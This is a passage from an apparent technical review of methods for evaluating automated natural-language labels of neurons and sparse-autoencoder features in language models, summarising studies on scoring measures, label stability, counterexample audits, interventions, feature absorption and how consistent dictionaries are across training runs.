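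The result for directions is less damaging than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 directions could reach a given concept's direction. But a feature can respond to a concept without matching its direction exactly. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to one at right angles to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this network typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training had plenty of room to move the features towards real concepts. A label describes when a feature fires, and training could also change the part that determines this. When Korznikov and colleagues made that part random, most labels scored badly, as they should.

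The experiment is better evidence about dictionaries than about labels. A good average score doesn't show that a dictionary has found the directions the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Scores that miss a wrong label

Another kind of control makes a correct label wrong by a known amount. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, start with a neuron that fires on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They compare three measures:

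- Recall is the share of the neuron's active pictures that the label covers.
- Precision is the share of the pictures covered by the label on which the neuron fires.
- Intersection over union is the number of pictures that are both active and covered, divided by the number that are either.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
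| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell "pet" from "dog". Only the last measure picks out the right answer.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on image and language models. They treated each correct label as a list of the inputs it covers. In one test, they randomly removed about half the list, which makes the label too narrow. In the other, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, which makes the label too broad. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests, on both real units and simulated ideal ones. Only five passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and two measures designed for rare events.

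Balanced accuracy failed, detecting the overly broad label for real units only 54% of the time. Correlation detected it 60% of the time on a mix of top and random inputs, which is OpenAI's method, and almost 100% of the time on a uniform sample.

Suppose a feature fires on 10 passages out of 10,000, and a label covers those 10 and 10 others. Half of the label's matches are false, so its intersection over union is 10/20, or 0.5. But its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because it accepts all the active passages and rejects 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive ones. A typical detection test is even less likely to expose the mistake, since a sample of 100 inactive passages would contain one of the 10 false matches only about a tenth of the time.

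Unfortunately, the better measures need very large random samples when a feature is rare, and OpenAI adopted its mixture to avoid exactly that.

### Scores that change when the label does not

If a score measures what a label means, rewording the label should make little difference. van der Ben and colleagues tested this along with three other changes: a different explainer, a different collection of text and a new random draw of active passages. They used two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. To measure stability, they used the intraclass correlation:

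$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variation between features}}{\text{variation between features} + \text{variation within features}}$$

It is near 1 if each feature keeps roughly the same score when the setting changes, and near 0 if the score says almost nothing lasting about the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues count anything below 0.5 as poor. In each cell, the figure for Pythia comes before the figure for Apertus:

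| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Simulation and detection pass the rewording test comfortably, but fuzzing fails it. All three do badly when the passages change. Some of the variation between collections of text may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between two collections of general web text, where this explanation doesn't apply.

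The design of the sparse autoencoder accounted for at most 11% of the variation. That maximum was for detection on Apertus, where the collection of text accounted for 50%. So if two papers report different scores for two designs, the difference may come from the test settings. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single judge model and one layer of each subject model, so they may have missed other sources of variation.

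Stability alone wouldn't show that a score measures the label, since a rule that counts marks could be perfectly stable. As Chen points out, a study of stability can't detect a cue that is present in every setting, because that cue adds no variation.

### Better reporting, and scoring without labels

Chen proposes that researchers report every score alongside the score of the best label-free rule on the same items. A score would count as evidence for a label only if it beat that rule and a shuffled label did not. Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores for GPT-2 fail this standard, at 0.838 compared with 0.969 for the label-free rule. Jev's scores on natural text pass, since rules based on position scored close to zero there.

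The standard is strict, because a judge that does nothing wrong still fails it whenever the items are badly built, as probably happened with Llama in the fuzzing test. Chen therefore also recommends fixing the items, by cutting passages at random positions and marking inactive passages the same way as active ones. For simulation, researchers should report how much of the score comes from predictions within texts. For Jev on natural text, these predictions accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331 score.

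Heap and colleagues want comparisons with random networks to become routine, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random autoencoders for the same purpose. van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to name the text collection and the explainer, say how they chose the passages and how many draws they made, and report at least one measure of stability. They recommend repeating the random draw as the least demanding check. Comparing the wording of the labels can't replace it, because labels often stayed similar while their scores changed a lot.

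Researchers can also evaluate features without labels. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell its active passages from inactive ones, whether or not anyone can put the difference into words. In their main test, a person or a language model sees four passages where the feature fires and one where it doesn't, and has to find the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

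Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves for 105 features of a small language model and were right 64% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can do most of this work. The intruder also has marked tokens, chosen at random, so it would be worth checking whether the placement of the marks reveals the intruder.

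A version that needs less compute uses a small model to turn passages into lists of numbers, then checks whether the lists for passages that activate the feature are close together. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, but only after extra training on features that already had good label scores, so the method isn't entirely independent of labels.

Paulo and Belrose also compared their intruder scores with ordinary label scores for the same features. The correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that fuzzing is the least reliable score. The two teams used different models and passages, which may explain some of the disagreement, but for now there is no good reason to trust either score by itself.

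Scoring without labels helps separate two kinds of failure. If people can find the intruder but the label scores badly, the explainer has probably missed a pattern. If they can't find it, the feature may have no pattern that people can recognise, and a better explainer might not help. The method could also pick up concepts that people can recognise but have no short phrase for, which is useful for concept mapping. It can't show whether a particular label is right, though, and the "papers" feature from the untrained network would probably pass the intruder test easily.

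## Testing labels with counterexamples and interventions

A label is a claim about a unit, and it can be false. If a neuron's label is "days of the week", the neuron should fire on "Thursday" but not on "Facebook". If the model also uses the neuron to keep track of the day, changing the neuron's activation should change what the model writes about days. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested both expectations on OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL.

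### An audit of the best labels

Huang and colleagues drew a random sample of 300 labels from those with an explanation score of at least 0.8, which by their count were the top 0.6%. To find things that a label wrongly covered, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and to put each one in a sentence. To find things that it wrongly left out, they searched a large collection of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, judged over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. They then calculated precision and recall, and combined the two into a single measure:

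$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On average, a neuron failed to fire on about a third of what its label covered (precision 0.64), and the label left out half of what the neuron fired on (recall 0.50). F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, averaged 0.56. Pairing the labels with random neurons reduced F1 to zero, so the labels did contain information about their own neurons.

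F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original explanation score across 300 labels, all of which had original scores between 0.8 and 1. Correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak, so this doesn't show that the original score is worthless. But among these labels, the ones people would trust most, a higher score was no sign of a more accurate label.

The audit was strict in counting any activation above zero, since OpenAI had shown its explainer only the texts where each neuron fires most strongly. Some of the missing recall probably comes from weak activations that no short label would cover.

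Many of the mistakes were of other kinds. One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them, so the label had left out the preposition. Another neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact", and the neuron fired about as strongly on the big changes as on the small ones. Of the 100 labels they inspected for this kind of error, at least six involved opposites. In most of the others, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to its label, which suggests that it had several meanings.

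They also considered whether a concept might be spread over several neurons with similar labels. A simple classifier trained on the activations of 16 such neurons reached an F1 of 0.73, but one trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. The labels therefore barely helped in choosing which neurons to combine.

### Why random texts miss the mistakes

Huang and colleagues used an invented example to show how a label can have a near-perfect explanation score and still be half wrong. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's mixed score used five texts where the neuron fires strongly and five random ones. The first five contain "2000", and the label gets them right. The mistake will normally show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share *p* of all texts do, the chance of this is

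$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the label's mistake. Catching it 95% of the time would take roughly 3,000 random texts. But anyone who reads the label can see that "2001" is worth trying. If half of the test sentences contain "2000" and half contain "2001", the neuron fires only on those with "2000", and the label's precision is 0.5.

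This shortcut depends on being able to list examples of the concept, which is easy for years and colours. It would be much harder for a concept people don't already have, because neither they nor the model writing the test sentences would know which examples to try.

### What a label covers

Testing a label also requires deciding what it means. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003. Huang and colleagues chose to include it, and wrote that "the explanations often need their own explanations".

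They think this is a general problem with ordinary language. One of OpenAI's labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. In conversation, people can clear up this kind of ambiguity by asking what the speaker meant, but someone reading a stored label can't.

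Huang and colleagues considered having explainers write in a restricted, less ambiguous English. Because readers would need training to understand it, the researchers suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better. This works well for labels about spelling, which they checked with short programs and which were also more precise than the rest (0.78 against 0.62). It is hard to see how a program would work for "deception". Concept mapping is also supposed to produce descriptions that people understand, so a program that nobody can read would defeat the purpose. It might be more practical to store each label with a few borderline cases and say which ones the label covers.

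### Swapping activations between prompts

A neuron can fire on exactly the right words without the model using it. To test whether the model uses a neuron, Huang and colleagues needed tasks that depend on a concept and that GPT-2 XL always gets right. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They would record a neuron's activation on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", then rerun the first prompt with that value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes in the expected way.

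A single neuron was unlikely to pass the test, so they swapped groups of neurons. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that covered the labels of about 80,000 neurons. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They selected 1%, 6%, 12% and so on of the neurons in three ways: taking those ranked highest by their labels and label scores, choosing at random, and taking those whose activations most closely followed the concept in the test prompts.

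On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did no better than the random ones, so the labels didn't help in deciding which neurons to edit. On numbers, the label-chosen neurons did better than the random ones but far worse than those chosen by activation.

The third way of choosing neurons shows that the test could be passed. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best followed the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the output as predicted. So the labels failed to identify the neurons that mattered, but individual neurons were also too small a unit for this kind of claim.

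The comparison was somewhat unfair to the labels. Choosing by activation used the test prompts themselves, and some concepts had few labels to choose from. Only 0.3% of all labels were about time expressions, so even a group of 1% may have consisted mostly of neurons with other labels. The labels did help for numbers, the most common concept at 13%. But a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation, because choosing by label did no better than chance for verbs, which had 9% of the labels.

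### The same concept in another alphabet

The audit examined neurons. Features from sparse autoencoders should be easier to label correctly, since each is meant to stand for one concept. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether such features still respond to a concept when the wording, language or alphabet changes. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the letters can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

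Karne used 300 sentences and the open model Gemma 3 27B. For each sentence, the test covered features that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, provided that their labels on Neuronpedia described content and not, say, punctuation. Karne then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
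|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

English and Russian have an advantage in this table because every feature had already fired on a version of the sentence in both languages, so the fairest comparison is between the two Serbian columns. They are almost equal at layer 16, but by layer 53 features miss the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. Karne attributes this to features working best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large web archive and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian web text is more often in Latin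 script.

The miss rates may be too high, because Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that fired on the skier's name but not on the full stop would count as a miss. The miss rates also reflect the features more than the labels. Rewording the label "Olympic athletes", for example, would not make the feature fire on Cyrillic text. When Karne put back the features whose labels described surface form, the results were statistically indistinguishable, and a second explainer's labels led to the same pattern.

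The label doesn't mention this gap, though it could. In a sample of features with this gap, most labels accurately described the features' own top passages, so checking those passages would usually reveal nothing wrong. Karne gives the example of a researcher who monitors a model with a feature labelled "deception". If that feature works mainly in English, the researcher could miss deception in Serbian. Karne suggests giving explainers passages in several languages, which seems worth doing, although nobody would think of every kind of variation that might matter.

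### Near misses

Researchers can also look for counterexamples among passages that resemble the concept but don't activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used passages where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. For a feature about one famous bridge, these might be passages about other bridges.

An open Qwen model and an open Mistral model took turns writing labels and judging them. The score was the probability that the judge would rate a randomly drawn active passage above a randomly drawn inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. For randomly chosen features of Gemma 2 9B, with Qwen writing the labels, the score fell from 0.833 when the inactive passages were random to 0.675 when they were near misses, a loss of almost half the labels' advantage over guessing. Scores also fell, by varying amounts,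 in all eight subject models, whichever model wrote the labels. They ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 with random passages and from 0.64 to 0.71 with near misses.

Near misses are a hard test of a label, and sometimes an unreasonable one, because no short label could distinguish two features that divide a concept between them in a way people wouldn't. But under ordinary scoring, labels clearly get a lot of credit for getting the general topic right.

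### Separating the kinds of failure

A single score also doesn't reveal what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures instead. The last two columns give average results for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 features from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | What it tests | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do texts written from the label activate the unit more than ordinary texts do? | 0.67 | 0.57 |
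| Responsiveness | In real texts, does the unit fire more strongly where the concept is present? | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | Are the unit's strongest activations all on the concept? | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the unit make the model write more about the concept? | 0.01 | 0.17 |

One feature fired on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was about belts. Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages where it fired mentioned a belt. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts produces sentences about clothing rather than the idiom. Another unit responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered both clarity and purity. For a third, the label named the main concept correctly and only purity was low, as expected if the unit had other meanings.

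Surprisingly, neurons have clearer labels than features. Puri and colleagues think this is because features are more specific, so a slightly wrong label leads to texts that miss the feature altogether. Finer concepts are harder to put into words even when they are the right ones, which fits their finding that clarity was lower, at 0.46, in a dictionary with four times as many features.

They also examined existing labels for neurons in a Llama model and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that a high score is weak evidence of what else a neuron fires on.

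Faithfulness is the weakest of the four by far. Puri and colleagues let the model continue random texts while they multiplied the unit's activation by various factors, and another model judged how many continuations contained the concept. If *R*₀ is that share with the unit switched off and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest share with any of the factors, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

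with a minimum of zero. If 2% of continuations mention the concept when the unit is off and 19% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.17/0.98, or about 0.17. This is the average for features. The average of 0.01 for neurons is practically nothing, especially since picking the best of several settings pushes the number up by luck. The measure does overlook units that suppress a concept, which score zero even if their labels are right.

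Replacing a small Llama model with a stronger explainer, GPT-4o, raised purity from 0.61 to 0.73 but faithfulness only from 0.15 to 0.17. Both explainers had seen only passages where the feature fired, which contain no direct evidence of how the feature affects the model's output.

### Labels for effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave explainers the evidence they had lacked about how a feature affects the model's output. In one example, a feature fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

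They had two ways of finding a feature's effects. The first needs only one calculation:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

Here **d** is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies to its last activations, and *W*ᵤ is the table of numbers it uses to turn them into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest entries in **w** are the ones that the feature promotes most directly, and the explainer writes a label from a list of them. The second way is to amplify the feature while the model reads 32 random passages and list the tokens whose scores change most. Both require far less computation than searching a large collection of text for passages where the feature fires.

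They tested these labels and ordinary ones on inputs and on outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, each produced by amplifying a different feature, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

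Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence usually beat either kind alone on both tests. The ordinary method is therefore useful but incomplete, and adding evidence about effects takes little extra work.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then read both kinds of label for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described complementary aspects of the feature, and for another 23% the effect-based label was a more general version of the ordinary one. For the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation, so a feature can have two very different labels that are both right.

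Labels based on effects can help activate features that appear never to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features and wrote prompts for them based on the tokens they promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from one part of the model and 9% of those from another. Usually a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. Some gaps in the public databases are therefore due to the choice of text, not the features.

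This approach can only describe effects that show up as particular tokens, so it would work poorly for a feature that tracks a token's position in the text. The output test is also noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge.

Paulo and colleagues had already proposed a way to score labels for effects, called intervention scoring. A language model reads text that the subject model wrote while the feature was amplified or otherwise changed, and estimates how probable the label is as a description. It does the same for text written without the change. The score is the average difference between the two:

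$$S = \text{average of } \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{changed text}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})$$

If the label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after normal text and 1 in 100 after changed text, *S* is log 10, or about 2.3. A strong enough intervention can make any feature look easy to describe, because the model ends up repeating the same few words. Researchers should therefore compare only interventions that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

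One feature studied by Paulo and colleagues made the model write words related to reputation. No simple description fit the passages where it fired, and its detection score was 0.6, not much better than guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between intervention scores and several of the usual scores. Features that are easy to describe by their inputs may often be hard to describe by their effects, and vice versa.

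Paulo and colleagues also argue that, in more capable models, a feature's effects may be easier to describe than the conditions under which it fires. Describing those conditions requires approximating all the computation that leads up to the feature, which may be very complicated in a model doing difficult work. The feature's influence on the output could still be simple. If they are right, this would help concept mapping, because an assistant might be able to say what an unfamiliar concept does before anyone can say what it is. But it would work only for concepts whose effects people can recognise.

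### How inputs and effects come apart

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, explain the mismatch from the way an autoencoder is built. Each feature consists of two lists of numbers, and only one of them determines when the feature fires:

$$f_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i + b_i), \qquad \text{contribution} = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The feature reads the model's activations **x** through **e**ᵢ, and the function σ and the offset *b*ᵢ set most of the results to zero. When the result isn't zero, the feature adds a multiple of its direction **d**ᵢ to the rebuilt activations, which affects later layers. An explainer that sees only passages where the feature is active learns about **e**ᵢ, but the feature's effect depends on **d**ᵢ and on what later layers do with it. Training encourages **e**ᵢ and **d**ᵢ to work together in rebuilding activations, but doesn't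 require them to correspond to the same human concept.

Liu and Deng checked how many features have a direction that promotes a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". Only about a quarter did in two Gemma 2 models. The exact shares depend on the cutoff, which they chose after inspecting examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share went from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. Many of Llama's early features instead recognise particular input tokens, so an explainer given only evidence about effects would miss much of what happens early in such a model.

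They tested the predicted effects by setting one feature at a time to zero. Removing a feature that had passed the coherence test changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparable features that had failed the test, the median change was at most 0.13.

Some features have a function that neither kind of label would mention. Attention determines which earlier tokens a model draws information from, and Liu and Deng found features that mainly affect where the next layer's attention goes. When they removed such a feature, the attention it was supposed to control changed by a median of 9 to 2,161 times as much as when they removed a comparable feature. A label based on the surrounding text might be true of such a feature but unrelated to its function.

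Delisle and Tan found another group of features that seem mostly to help the autoencoder reconstruct activations. In models such as GPT-2, a few enormous activations lie along a single direction, and the autoencoder uses dozens of features to reconstruct it. Those features dominate the list of features whose removal does the most damage. Qwen's labels for the 100 most damaging features in GPT-2 scored only 0.47 even with random inactive passages, slightly worse than guessing. Mistral's labels scored 0.67. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the autoencoder, the scores rose to 0.73 and 0.72. The Gemma and Llama models didn't have this problem, so important features don't always have bad labels. But a feature doesn't necessarily stand for a concept just because the model's predictions get worse without it.

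### Label quality and steering

If labels described effects well, autoencoders with better labels should also be better for steering, but the comparison of 90 autoencoders found only a weak link. Wang and colleagues broke this result down by how many features fire on each token. The agreement between the rankings for label quality and steering was 0.54 when about 50 features fired, but −0.22 when about 520 did. Label quality may therefore be a fair guide to steering in very sparse autoencoders, although each of these figures comes from only 15 autoencoders.

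The link between label quality and steering seems to disappear among the features that most change the model's confidence in its next token, but this result calls for some caution. Wang and colleagues measured the percentage by which choosing those features improved steering, and this improvement had an agreement of −0.07 with label quality. An autoencoder that steers badly to begin with has more room for a large percentage gain, so this doesn't show that good labels are irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

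Wang and colleagues scored steered text from 0 to 2, according to whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Choosing features by their effect on confidence, without using the labels, raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.17 to 0.40 in Qwen 2.5 3B. The averages more than doubled but were still low. For now, anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour should measure what a feature does before relying on its label.

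## Units with several meanings or part of one

A label can be poor because the explainer missed a pattern, or because the unit has no single pattern to describe. Better explainers should help with the first problem but not the second. If the second problem causes most of the poor labels, better explainers won't improve labels much until researchers find better units to label.

### Why one phrase may not be enough

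Superposition, the storing of concepts as overlapping patterns across neurons, can leave one neuron with several meanings. Here is an invented case with two neurons and three concepts:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic citation | 1 | 0 |
| Korean text | 0 | 1 |
| HTTP request | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Later layers can still separate the three, because each has its own pattern. But neuron 1 fires on both citations and HTTP requests. The label "academic citations" leaves out the requests, and a phrase broad enough for both, such as "text with a fixed format", also covers recipes and bus timetables, so the best an explainer can do is list both meanings.

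Sharing neurons can make their activations ambiguous. A Korean article with a citation in it would set both neurons to 1, which looks like a very strong HTTP request. Sharing works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Real networks have thousands of neurons, so their patterns can overlap much less than the ones in this example.

### One neuron, three clean labels

Neurons like this misled people before language models started writing labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took sentences from four collections of text and read the ten from each that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about what songs mean. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940.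 In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one collection would have confidently written a label that didn't fit the others.

Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. The two annotators assigned to each set both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also both saw one in 82% of the sets from random directions, which there is no particular reason to expect the network to use. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

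Top examples mislead in this way because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, even if that topic doesn't become more common along the direction as a whole. The top ten from another collection may share a different topic. The four collections of sentences occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, since a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which one a sentence came from.

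In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the unusual sentences.

They did find some consistent meanings by looking at the whole range of activations. They divided each collection into fifths by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In any single collection, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections, though chance would produce almost none.

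Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Parkhamchuk and Payne report in *Automating interpretability with agents* that a feature's top activations often suggest a clean pattern, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of all activations, look different and much noisier.

### Features that divide

Sparse autoencoders still helped a lot. In Anthropic's 2023 comparison, a human rater found a clear meaning in the typical feature and none in the typical neuron. But features have problems too, some of which get worse as dictionaries grow.

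In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. A mathematics feature might split into algebra and geometry features, for example. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier to recognise a first letter from one feature, then from two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. Such a split does little harm, since both features can have accurate labels and anyone interested in the letter can use both.

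Some splits are much harder to label. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes autoencoders for a task with two names in each sentence. The names can come in only two orders, but the autoencoders divided this attribute among ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common. The features were also more similar than chance across training runs and datasets, so the division was not just noise. It may not be a failure, because the attribute might not belong in the most economical description of the network's activations. In that case, people would be looking for a concept that the network's own ontology doesn't have.

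### Features with gaps

Feature absorption is a more serious problem, because it makes a feature look more reliable than it is. In one Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on words starting with S. Its F1 was 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", a word the model can spell. A feature that responds to "short" and "SHORT" fired instead.

The "short" feature also carried information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to find a direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" feature made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter. Removing only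 the part of its direction that didn't match the probe's had no significant effect.

The penalty that makes features sparse also causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions **p** and **c**, which both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation for the word "short" is **p** + **c**. The easiest dictionary for people to read would rebuild it from both features, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. But the second feature can do the job alone if its direction is a mixture of the two:

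$$\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c} = \sqrt{2}\times\frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixed direction also has length 1, and the copy is just as exact, but the total strength is only √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on "short".

Absorption can occur even when the dictionary has room for every concept. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four features on artificial data with four known concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing whenever both were present. In real models, they found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

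An explainer given only passages where the feature fires can't detect the gaps. A correct label would be "words that start with S, except 'short' and some others", and the exceptions come from the autoencoder's training, not from anything people would call a concept. The Arabic-script feature that often doesn't fire on "al-" may be similar, since another Arabic-script feature fires there.

Spelling is a convenient test because the right answers are known, but the problem seems to extend beyond spelling. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity: they often don't fire on text where they should. Chanin and colleagues worry most about features for bias or deception, because researchers need to know that these will fire every time. Researchers are trying to fix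 absorption by building hierarchies into the dictionary, as in *Tree SAE* (2026).

### Different dictionaries from the same network

If a network had one true list of concepts and autoencoders could find it, two training runs should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers they started from. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. A feature counted as shared if its directions for reading and writing activations both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

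Dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the others. Larger dictionaries had fewer features in common, while longer training increased the overlap. The type of autoencoder also affects the overlap. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used an older design and smaller dictionaries.

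Many unmatched features had labels that scored well, although shared features had better labels on average. One unmatched feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary fired on single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had only the second dictionary could easily have concluded that the network has no feature for country names in legal citations.

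A dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from known features and found that autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up a network's activations, not a complete list of what the network uses.

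### Labels with several parts

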